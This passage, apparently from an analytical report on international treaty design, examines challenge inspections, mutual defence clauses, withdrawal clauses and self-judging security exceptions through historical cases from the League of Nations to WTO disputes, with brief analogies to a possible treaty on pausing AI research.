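The threat of being caught by an inspection depends on how likely somebody is to request one and how likely the inspectors are to then find proof. Suppose a government considering cheating estimates these probabilities at 5% and 60%, which gives it a 3% chance of being caught this way. Better equipment that raised the chance of finding proof to 90% would increase this only to 4.5%, whereas raising the chance of a request to 50% would increase it to 30%. The numbers are invented, but after almost thirty years without a request, the government has good reason to think a request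 is unlikely.

Syria is strong evidence against deterrence. It joined the convention in 2013, but Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW verified that the declared stockpile had been destroyed (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018 after an attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection might have tested their suspicions about particular buildings but might not have revealed the whole programme. The government concealed much of the programme even though OPCW teams had been working in Syria for years. In June 2026 the new authorities added sites and munitions missing from the original declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human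 rights group.

One failure doesn't prove that the threat never deterred anyone else. The absence of requests doesn't settle the question either, because it could result from deterrence or from states' reluctance to ask. Internal records from a government that had reason to fear inspectors would be better evidence. In January 2026 Syria gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents, more than 50,000 pages. If such records showed that officials cancelled a project because another state might demand an inspection, that would be evidence of deterrence. If officials discussed at length how to mislead the regular inspection teams but never mentioned a challenge inspection, the power to demand one probably made little difference. Records from governments that considered a programme and decided against it would be even more valuable, but they rarely become public.

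A state that took the threat of an inspection seriously would expect others to be ready to carry it out, so governments' preparations are another clue. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not met the convention's requirement to name the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because of unpaid American contributions, and planned to pause operational activities in December.

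States do use inspection rights that require no accusation. Under the New START treaty on nuclear arms, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's bases. They made 328 visits between 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the inspections. Neither had requested a challenge inspection of the other's chemical sites, which suggests that the accusation deters governments more than the intrusion does. But the New START visits also depended on political relations, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them.

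## Mutual defence clauses in 2001 and 2015

Governments have used mutual defence clauses, which oblige members to help when one of them is attacked, though they have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection. NATO's members provisionally invoked their clause a day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Union's members accepted France's request for help under theirs four days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people. In both cases each government chose its own response, whereas a much stricter clause from 1920 had tried to fix the response in advance.

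### A war against all members

Members of the League of Nations promised in its Covenant to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the ruling before going to war. Under Article 16, a member that broke these promises by going to war committed an act of war against all the others, who had to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council would recommend what forces each should contribute.

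The article did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, an American law review article from the 1920s, describes how the members filled this gap in 1921. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought that only the Council could decide. The Dutch delegate, supported by Britain, wanted each state to judge for itself. This view prevailed, so the Council could only recommend measures and a starting date. Smaller states had good reasons for caution. Sweden feared that a great power under blockade might occupy a weaker neighbour to protect its supplies. The members later proposed an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, but too few ratified it.

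The duty therefore remained strict on paper, but a government could avoid it by finding that no breach had occurred. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the League took seventeen months to find against it. Even then, the League did not declare that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so no member had to impose sanctions.

The League acted much faster when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, fourteen Council members agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, includes the minutes of what followed in the Assembly, where every member had a seat. Beneš, now its president, told the delegates that he needed "the assent of each Government individually" and would treat silence as agreement. Austria and Hungary, which had close ties to Italy, refused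 to join the finding. By December, Albania had also declined to take part in sanctions and Paraguay had put off considering them, the British prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1935). Every other member except the two at war had agreed to the measures.

This time the members agreed that the trigger had occurred but carried out only part of their duty. Article 16 required them to end all trade at once. Instead they chose from a list of measures. The newspaper report *Nations and Sanctions* counted 50 states in favour of an arms embargo, 47 for stopping loans and 46 for refusing Italian goods. They also banned some exports to Italy, but not oil, which its army needed. In December a League committee postponed an oil embargo indefinitely, according to *Oil Embargo*, another press report. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that July,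 as the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* records.

The UN Charter of 1945 made the Security Council responsible for deciding whether an act of aggression has occurred. The Council can order every member to impose sanctions or authorise them to use force. A government can no longer escape the duty by deciding for itself that there was no aggression, but any permanent member can veto the Council's decision. Article 51 therefore lets states defend themselves and one another until the Council acts. They must report their actions to the Council, as the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, pointed out to France and its partners in 2015. Modern mutual defence clauses rely on this article, so allies can respond even if the Council is deadlocked.

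### The wording of the two clauses

NATO's founding treaty dates from 1949, and the EU's clause took effect in 2009.

| | League, Article 16 | NATO, Article 5 | EU, Article 42(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A member goes to war in breach of the Covenant | An armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | Armed aggression on a member's territory |
| Decider | Each member | None named; in practice the members decide together by consensus | None named; the victim asks and the others respond |
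| Duty | End all trade and financial relations immediately | Take "such action as it deems necessary" | Give aid "by all the means in their power" |

The phrase in Article 5 was a compromise. European governments wanted a firmer promise of military help, but American senators would not accept a clause that could take the country to war without a vote in Congress. The treaty requires each ally to do something but lets it decide whether to use armed force.

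ECFR's *Article 42.7* attributes the EU's stronger wording to its origins in an older European alliance, created by the Brussels Treaty. A state could comply with NATO's clause by sending medical supplies if it honestly thought that was enough. Under the EU's clause, it would have to explain why it could not do more. But Article 42(7) protects the "specific character" of certain members' defence policies, which lets neutral states such as Ireland and Austria stay out of the fighting. EU members that belong to NATO still treat it as the basis of their collective defence.

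### September 2001

On 12 September the North Atlantic Council, on which all NATO members sit, agreed to treat the attacks as covered by Article 5 "if it is determined" that they had come from abroad. The statement (NATO, 2001) did not specify who would determine this. The condition let the allies show their support before anyone had established who was responsible.

The United States held most of the evidence. On 2 October an American official briefed the Council in a closed session, and NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, then announced that the condition had been met. According to NATO Review, the alliance's magazine, the United States confirmed that al-Qaeda had launched the attacks from abroad. The attacked state was therefore the main observer and, in effect, decided whether the condition had been met. This arrangement also let the United States share its intelligence with its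 allies without publishing it, which avoided a problem that discourages requests for chemical inspections.

Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures that the United States had requested, according to NATO (2001). They would share more intelligence, guard American facilities on their territory, open their airspace, ports and airfields, and replace American forces needed elsewhere. They would also help states that faced threats for supporting the campaign, send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and provide radar aircraft. NATO records that seven of these aircraft patrolled American skies from mid-October 2001 until mid-May 2002.

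The invocation did not turn the war in Afghanistan into a NATO operation. American and British forces began bombing on 7 October, and the United States chose which allies would join them. NATO took command of the international force in Kabul only in August 2003, and that force operated under a UN mandate.

Two other alliances reacted in the same way. ANZUS is a 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It commits each party to "act to meet the common danger" according to its own constitutional processes. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, invoked it on 14 September and later sent special forces, aircraft and ships. The United States had suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed ships, but New Zealand also sent special forces to Afghanistan. This suggests that sympathy and a wish for good relations with Washington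 mattered at least as much as the treaty.

Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, which covers the Americas, a two-thirds vote of the members can require all of them to impose sanctions, but can't compel any of them to use force. On 21 September 2001, at Brazil's initiative, their foreign ministers resolved that the September 11 attacks were attacks on every American state. But they ordered no sanctions, and mainly asked members to pursue and prosecute people involved. Mexico's president had called the treaty outdated four days before the attacks, and his government gave notice of withdrawal a year later.

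### Paris, November 2015

President François Hollande told the French parliament on 16 November that he would invoke Article 42(7), and the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, made the formal request the next day. DGAP, a German research institute, writes that the decision took the other EU states entirely by surprise. They all supported it immediately. Nobody asked for a finding that the attack came from abroad, although several of the attackers were French or Belgian citizens.

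France could have invoked two other clauses. Invoking NATO's Article 5 would have required agreement among 28 allies and added little to the existing US-led air campaign against Islamic State, the group behind the attacks. It might also have alienated Russia, which Hollande hoped to bring into a wider coalition. He flew to Moscow for this purpose on 26 November.

France invoked Article 42(7) even though the EU's solidarity clause, Article 222, explicitly covers terrorist attacks. Mediapart's *Overstretched France invokes EU mutual defence clause* explains that Article 222 would have given the European Commission a major role, whereas Article 42(7) let France make its own deals with each government. Article 222 also provides for help on the victim's own territory, and under the EU's rules a state can invoke it only if the crisis clearly exceeds its own capacity to respond. France wanted help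 abroad so that it could keep soldiers on its own streets while fighting in Syria, Iraq and the Sahel.

Le Drian called the invocation mainly a political act, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, but France also wanted practical contributions. The first offers came within days, and some governments needed parliamentary approval, Anghel and Cirlig (2015) report in *Activation of Article 42(7) TEU*. These were among the main responses:

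| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Germany | Reconnaissance jets, a tanker aircraft, a frigate and up to 1,200 troops for the campaign against Islamic State; up to 650 troops for the UN mission in Mali |
| Britain | Use of its air base in Cyprus and help with refuelling; air strikes in Syria from 3 December |
| Belgium | A frigate to escort France's aircraft carrier |
| Netherlands | Extended its air strikes from Iraq into Syria in 2016 |
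| Finland | Extra peacekeepers in Lebanon, which freed French troops |
| Ireland | More trainers for the EU mission in Mali |

Germany is the best evidence that the clause changed what governments did. Germany had previously only armed and trained Kurdish and Iraqi forces, and the government cited Article 42(7) when it asked parliament to approve the new mission. Britain is weaker evidence because Prime Minister David Cameron already wanted to extend British air strikes to Syria. Italy refused to join the bombing in Syria, and nobody accused it of breaking the treaty.

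### Since 2015

Neither clause is publicly known to have been invoked again up to late 2026. States that felt threatened have instead used NATO's Article 4, which entitles any member to request consultations but obliges the others only to consult. Poland used it in September 2025 after about twenty Russian drones entered its airspace, and Estonia used it later that month after an incursion by Russian fighter jets. NATO responded to the drones by sending more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members.

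A clause based on "armed attack" is hard to apply to incidents of this kind. A drone that damages a house may be a deliberate attack, a test of defences or an accident, and a government that invokes Article 5 too early risks a public refusal by its allies. Sabotage and cyberattacks raise similar doubts. EU ministers discussed a common response to such "hybrid" attacks in September 2026 and wanted it to work alongside NATO, according to Euronews' *EU hybrid response must work ‘hand in hand’ with NATO, ministers say* (2026).

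Earlier that month Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European Security Council and an emergency protocol modelled on Article 4. Großwald's *Von der Leyen Proposes a European Article 4, a European Security Council* (2026) notes that neither proposal has a date or a legal basis. The protocol would give governments a way to consult before an incident is serious enough for Article 42(7), but it would not make their duties under that article more specific.

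### Easy to invoke, hard to breach

Governments probably found it easier to agree that the clauses applied because they could choose their own response. In September 2001 nineteen NATO governments reached consensus within a day, before they knew who had attacked or what the United States would do next. Some of them would surely have hesitated if agreeing had committed them to send troops. When Japan invaded Manchuria, the League's members faced a fixed and costly duty, and they avoided the finding that would have activated it. They had other reasons too, including the Depression and the fact that the United States was not a member, so the comparison is only suggestive.

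The explanation works less well for 2015. Article 42(7) doesn't require a vote, so a reluctant government could not have blocked the French request. But the freedom to choose how to help gave governments no reason to dispute it. Neutral Ireland could agree that France was the victim of armed aggression without having to carry out airstrikes.

Critics can fairly object that a duty is worth little if the party bound by it decides how much to do. Such a duty resembles UNIDROIT's example of a sale that happens only "if A decides to sell", except that an ally must do what it considers necessary, which may be more than it would like to do. But proving that a government privately thought more was necessary would be extremely difficult, and no court has ruled on such a claim. The 2001 and 2015 cases also don't settle how much allies would do under pressure, because the United States asked for little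 in 2001, preferring to run the war itself, and France was never in danger of defeat.

Stricter wording would not have solved this problem on its own. The League's members had to end all trade with an aggressor and did not. The EU's members had to help an attacked member by all the means in their power, and some sent very little. Neither clause gave anyone the authority to set each member's share, whereas the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rules set shares by formula. NATO partly compensates with a permanent command, detailed defence plans and, since 2017, multinational forces stationed in the Baltic states and Poland. An attack on Estonia would probably also hit British and French soldiers, which would leave their governments much less room to decide that no action was necessary.

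A loose duty also works better for military help than for restrictions. Each state's military help adds to the total, so a Belgian frigate was useful to France even though Italy stayed out of the bombing. But a restriction can fail if a few states ignore it. Austria and Hungary kept trading with Italy in 1935, which gave Italy a way around the sanctions and made them more costly for the states that had given up the trade. An agreement to pause AI research would have the same weakness if each state could choose its own response, because a laboratory that kept working could gain on those that had stopped.

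## Withdrawal when supreme interests are threatened

Many arms control treaties have release clauses that let a state withdraw if its supreme interests are threatened. Unlike mutual defence clauses, these end a state's duties, including any dormant obligations it has never had to perform.

The best-known of these supreme-interest clauses is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most of the world's states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a party that wants to withdraw must do four things:

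1. It must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have occurred.
2. It must decide that these events have jeopardised its country's supreme interests.
3. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.
4. It must include a statement of the events in its notice.

### How the negotiators arrived at the wording

The first half of the clause comes from the partial test ban of 1963. That treaty also required three months' notice, but the text read out in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1963) did not require a state to give reasons or inform the Security Council.

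*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) describes the vague phrase "extraordinary events" as a compromise. Bunn had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. In 1963 the British and Americans wanted to list the events that would justify leaving, such as a breach by another party or a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty. They also proposed a conference where the parties could assess the situation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general formula, partly because a list would have been an implicit reference to China, which was about to become a nuclear power.

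*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) recounts how several governments tried and failed to change the clause during the NPT talks. Brazil wanted to let a state leave over circumstances that "may affect" its supreme interests. Nigeria suggested that a state could leave if its neighbours' refusal to join threatened the balance of power in its region. Romania wanted to drop the statement of reasons.

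Later treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, used similar wording with a longer notice period. The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and the INF Treaty banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The landmine convention of 1997 has a different kind of exit clause.

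| Treaty | Condition for leaving | Notice | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Supreme interests | 3 months | No |
| NPT, 1968 | Supreme interests | 3 months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Supreme interests | 6 months | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Supreme interests | 6 months | Yes |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | None, but no exit during an armed conflict | 6 months | Yes |

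### North Korea leaves with one day's notice

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had requested a special inspection. A British minister told Parliament that North Korea had cited that request and Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise (Hansard). The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June, but North Korea suspended it on 11 June after talks with the United States.

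The 1994 deal with Washington collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December, according to the IAEA, North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave. On 10 January 2003, it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

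The *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) blamed the United States for calling North Korea part of an "axis of evil", targeting it for a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and stopping its oil deliveries. It also called the IAEA a servant of the United States. The statement denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons, but North Korea tested one less than four years later.

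Bunn and Timerbaev consider the withdrawal unjustified. Exercises like Team Spirit were routine and did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. In 2003 North Korea relied on the timing of its 1993 notice, but gave reasons that were not in that notice. The new reasons were somewhat better than the earlier ones, since a threat of nuclear attack is related to the treaty's subject, but they should have required a new three-month wait.

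That wait would have ended on 10 April 2003. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), the date passed without a Security Council statement because China and Russia had blocked an American-led effort to agree on one. The NPT's parties have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty.

### Two American withdrawals

On 13 December 2001, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it said that states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It said it therefore needed defences that the treaty prohibited.

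This was a gradual trend more than an extraordinary event. President George W. Bush linked it to the attacks of 11 September, but the attackers had used airliners, which missile defences could not have stopped. Russia nevertheless accepted that the treaty allowed the withdrawal. *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001) called the decision a mistake that did not threaten Russian security.

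An American official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Southeast Missourian, that the United States remained bound during the six-month notice period and could not carry out missile tests that the treaty barred. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. Within days the United States began building a missile defence site in Alaska.

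In the INF case, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared in December 2018 that Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and gave it sixty days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It also suspended its own obligations immediately, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). It could do so because the general law of treaties lets one party to a two-sided treaty suspend it if the other commits a serious breach. Russia denied the breach and suspended its participation the same day.

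The notice period therefore no longer restrained either side. It gave Russia six more months to destroy the missiles, but Russia did not destroy them. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and about two weeks later the United States tested a cruise missile of a type the treaty had banned. DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* (2019) reports that the Pentagon had announced its plans for the test in March.

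### An exit that closes in wartime

The convention banning anti-personnel landmines lets a state leave for any reason, as long as it explains the reason in full. But under Article 20, if the state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to prevent states from abandoning the ban during a war, when they would most want to use mines.

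In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the Ottawa Treaty. Each borders Russia and cited the worsening security situation. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, by Sweden's defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's change of mind above all to what the war in Ukraine had shown about Russian strategy and tactics. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Zaghloul's *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

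Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. Instead, it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention does not allow this, according to Global Rift.

The wartime rule therefore kept Ukraine legally bound but did not make it comply. The rule did not apply to the five states that were still at peace, and it may even have encouraged them to leave, because waiting is risky for a government that expects to need mines in a future war. Such a government has to withdraw at least six months before the war begins.

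### Iran and the NPT in late 2026

By late November 2026 Iran had not given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but its parliament was openly discussing the idea. On 20 September a member, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted an urgent bill to leave the treaty, arguing that after two rounds of attacks on Iran, membership brought only harm. According to Veto, an Egyptian news site, another member replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He argued that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could be damaging.

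The pressure continued in November, when a senior member called withdrawal a popular demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament was ready to pass a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

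If Iran gives notice, it will have a stronger argument than North Korea had in 1993. Military attacks on nuclear sites are extraordinary events and clearly relate to the treaty's subject. Critics would answer that Iran helped cause the crisis by enriching uranium close to weapons grade. Iran would remain bound for three months after giving notice, which would give other governments time to negotiate. They would learn little in that time, however, because inspectors have already lost access to most of Iran's sites.

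### Does an easy exit make a treaty stronger?

Negotiators accepted these clauses because some important states might otherwise have stayed out. In 1963 American senators worried that China would soon test nuclear weapons above ground while the United States could not. The exit clause helped win their consent to ratification. China did test in October 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty and has never used the clause.

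The NPT's withdrawal clause served a similar purpose in Europe. Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while other countries kept theirs, and they feared that NATO, which protected them, might dissolve. Nielsen and Simpson describe the clause as a concession to such concerns. It let both governments take the view that the end of NATO would free them from the treaty. Both ratified in 1975, and neither has tried to withdraw.

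The objection is that such a treaty binds only the states that have little wish to break it, because the others can withdraw when it matters most. North Korea left just as it was about to resume making plutonium, and the European states left the landmine ban when they began to think they might need mines.

But a treaty without an exit clause might not have restrained North Korea either. In 1997 it tried to withdraw from the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General's office concluded that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. North Korea remained a party and submitted a report three years later, but its treatment of political prisoners hardly suggests that it felt bound. Leaving out an exit clause preserves a legal claim against a state, which can help in court or in the Security Council, but compliance depends on what other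 governments do about a breach.

Notice periods give those governments time to act. The best example is 1993, when North Korea and the United States used the three months to negotiate, and the withdrawal did not take effect that year. The drafters also wanted the Security Council to have time to respond if a withdrawal threatened peace, although in 2003 its members could not even agree on a statement.

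The duty to give reasons is most useful when the reason is something another party could change. The United States objected to Russia's 9M729 missile, so Russia knew exactly what it would have to destroy to save the INF Treaty. The American reason for leaving the ABM Treaty was the spread of missiles to other countries, which Russia could not have reversed. The duty also exposes weak reasons to criticism, but none of the governments that gave weak reasons changed its mind because of that criticism.

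### Leaving before the trigger

A dormant obligation is especially exposed to withdrawal, because a state that foresees the trigger further ahead than the treaty's notice period can leave before the duty binds it. Suppose Upland and Lowland's flood treaty lets either state leave on three months' notice. If a cloudburst gives Upland two days' warning, it can't leave in time. But if record snow falls in January, and engineers expect the thaw to push the river past seven metres in May, Upland can give notice at once and be out by the end of April.

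Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations that its operation has already created. If Upland left during a flood, Lowland could still claim for water that Upland had failed to hold back while it was bound. If Upland left before the flood, Lowland would have no such claim. In that case, if Lowland had been making yearly payments in return for the promise, Upland would have been paid for a duty it never performed.

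A state that leaves a treaty with continuing duties usually loses something immediately, such as its right to inspect a rival's bases. A state may lose little by leaving a treaty whose obligations have not yet been triggered.

Governments would probably see an AI research milestone approaching, so they could try to withdraw from a treaty before its duties began. Suppose the duties begin when AI performs 60% of a country's AI research. If the share is 40% and rising by five percentage points a month, the government has four months left. If withdrawal requires three months' notice, the government can wait another month before deciding. If it requires six months' notice, it is already too late to leave before the duties begin, unless the government gave notice based on an earlier and less certain forecast. A longer notice period therefore makes it harder to escape the duties as the milestone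 approaches, but it also makes joining less attractive.

Laboratories would see their own figures first, so a government's sudden notice of withdrawal would signal to its rivals that it expected to reach the milestone soon. The rivals could use the months before the withdrawal took effect to negotiate, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993, or they could withdraw too. A rule that barred withdrawal once AI reached the milestone would, like the landmine convention's wartime rule, give worried governments a reason to leave early.

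## Who may judge whether the condition is met

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This clause is self-judging, meaning the state itself decides whether the condition is met. Under a reviewable clause, a court, panel or other third party can review that decision.

A few words in a treaty can determine who judges whether the condition is met. Suppose the flood treaty excuses Upland from holding back water when releasing it is "necessary" to save the dam. Lowland can then ask a court whether the release was necessary. If the treaty instead excuses any release that Upland "considers necessary", the court can ask little more than whether Upland honestly thought so.

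Review also requires a court or panel with the power to hear the case. The conditions in the Early Notification Convention are reviewable in principle, but no state can take Russia or China to court over them because both opted out.

### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

The International Court of Justice relied on this difference in wording in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours, backed armed rebels and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The two countries' 1956 treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The judges noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) instead allows action that a state "considers necessary", so they judged necessity under the 1956 treaty themselves. They found that the mining could not be justified as necessary. They also saw no evidence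 that Nicaraguan policies, which Washington had criticised for four years, had become a threat to essential security by the time of the embargo.

The court took the same approach in 2003, when it reviewed American attacks on Iranian oil platforms under a treaty that also lacked the words "it considers".

The wording gave the court the power to judge, but the United States did not accept the result. It had already withdrawn from the Nicaragua case and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

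### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian freight

Article XXI of the GATT, now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, is a release clause. It lets a member set aside its trade obligations to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or the member must take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

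No WTO panel ruled on the clause until 2019. In 2016 Russia had stopped road and rail freight bound from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Russian-Ukrainian border directly. The freight had to detour through Belarus, and Russia banned some goods altogether. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that Article XXI was entirely self-judging and that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked it. The panel's report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejected this argument in several steps:

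1. The words "which it considers" could apply only to whether the action is necessary, or also to what the state's essential security interests are, or even to whether the listed circumstances exist.
2. They cannot apply to the listed circumstances, whose purpose is to limit the state's discretion. A limit that each state defined for itself would have no effect.
3. War and emergency are facts that an outsider can establish. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify.
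4. If the whole clause were self-judging, a member's trade obligations would depend on nothing but its own will.
5. A member may generally define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot simply relabel a trade interest. The less an emergency resembles war, the more precisely the member has to explain the interests at stake.
6. The measures must be at least plausible as protection for those interests. If they are, the member alone decides whether they are necessary.

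The fourth step is the objection that UNIDROIT's contract rules make to a sale "if A decides to sell".

The panel found support for its reading in the drafting history. In July 1947 the American delegates disagreed about whether each state should be the sole judge of the exception. One thought it would be better to abandon the project than to let any country escape its duties on the pretext of national security. Those who wanted some outside review won the vote, and the United States then proposed the text that became Article XXI.

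Russia won the case anyway. It refused to describe the emergency directly and instead asked whether certain hypothetical events would count, such as unrest in a neighbouring country that had lost control of its border. It also pointed to a report in which Ukraine mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this explanation "minimally satisfactory", because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as an armed conflict.

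The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis it had done much to create by annexing Crimea. UNIDROIT's software supplier, by contrast, could not rely on a refusal it had obtained by bribery. Drafters who want a different result in cases like Russia's have to exclude emergencies that a state brings on itself, and a third party would then have to decide whether the state caused the emergency.

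### The steel rulings

The United States agreed with Russia's legal position in that case and kept that view through four years of litigation over its own tariffs. USTR (2025), the American trade office, argues that only the country itself can make the subjective judgements of what its security interests are, whether they are essential, and what is necessary to protect them.

In 2018 the Trump administration imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, explains that the United States denied that the panels could judge the matter but also argued that the world's excess capacity to produce steel was an emergency. The United States cited statements of concern from the G7 and the OECD, but the WTO (2022)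 report on China's complaint notes that these covered many other economic topics too. The panel in that case found no emergency and recommended that the United States bring the duties into line with its obligations. Third World Network reports that the other three panels reached the same conclusion.

The United States said it would not remove the duties, according to FXEmpire's *WTO Finds U.S. Metals Import Tariffs Imposed by Trump Were Not Justified*. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked all appointments. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls this "appealing into the void", since it leaves a ruling unresolved indefinitely. The United States has now blocked the selection of new members for the 100th time (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th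 Time*). In June 2025 it doubled the steel duty to 50%.

Both sides have used the panels selectively. China retaliated against the steel duties without waiting for a ruling. When a panel found this retaliation illegal in August 2023, USTR (2023) welcomed the report. China, too, appealed to the WTO Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

Ambassador María Pagán made the best American argument in USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023). She objected that the panels seemed to let a state act only after irreparable damage, although governments have to anticipate threats. Any trigger that depends on proof has this problem. But the 2019 panel's definition includes latent conflict and heightened tension, so a state need not wait for war. Drafters can also write likely events into a condition without making it self-judging, as they did in the Early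 Notification Convention with the words "may result".

The United States now wants to settle the question by agreement. USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes that all WTO members adopt an official interpretation under which each member decides both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the clause, which is what Russia asked the panel to do in the freight case. The WTO's General Council has since ended a meeting without a concrete decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

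### What good faith adds

Even when a treaty lets a state act on what "it considers" to be true, a court can review part of the state's decision. In 2008 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Djibouti and France over the file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died in Djibouti in 1995. A 1986 treaty obliged the two countries to help each other's criminal investigations, but let either refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused to share the file because it contained intelligence documents.

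The court accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that France had to use it in good faith. France's reasons for refusing therefore had to be among those the treaty allowed, and the court found that they were. France still lost on a smaller point, because the treaty required a state to give reasons for refusing and France had told Djibouti only that it could not comply. The court declared this a breach but did not order France to hand over the file.

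A panel reviewing for good faith can also reject a weak excuse. In 2020 a WTO panel applied the 2019 test to Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that an emergency existed and that preventing the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve Saudi security. It found no such connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that showed beIN's channels. But a government with competent lawyers can usually find some connection between a measure and its security, so panels applying this test will reject only the most careless claims.

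### Where the other clauses fall

The table runs from the most self-judging clauses to the most reviewable, and takes account of practice as well as wording.

| Clause | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NPT exit clause | Self-judging | Each state decides whether events threaten its supreme interests, although it must give reasons |
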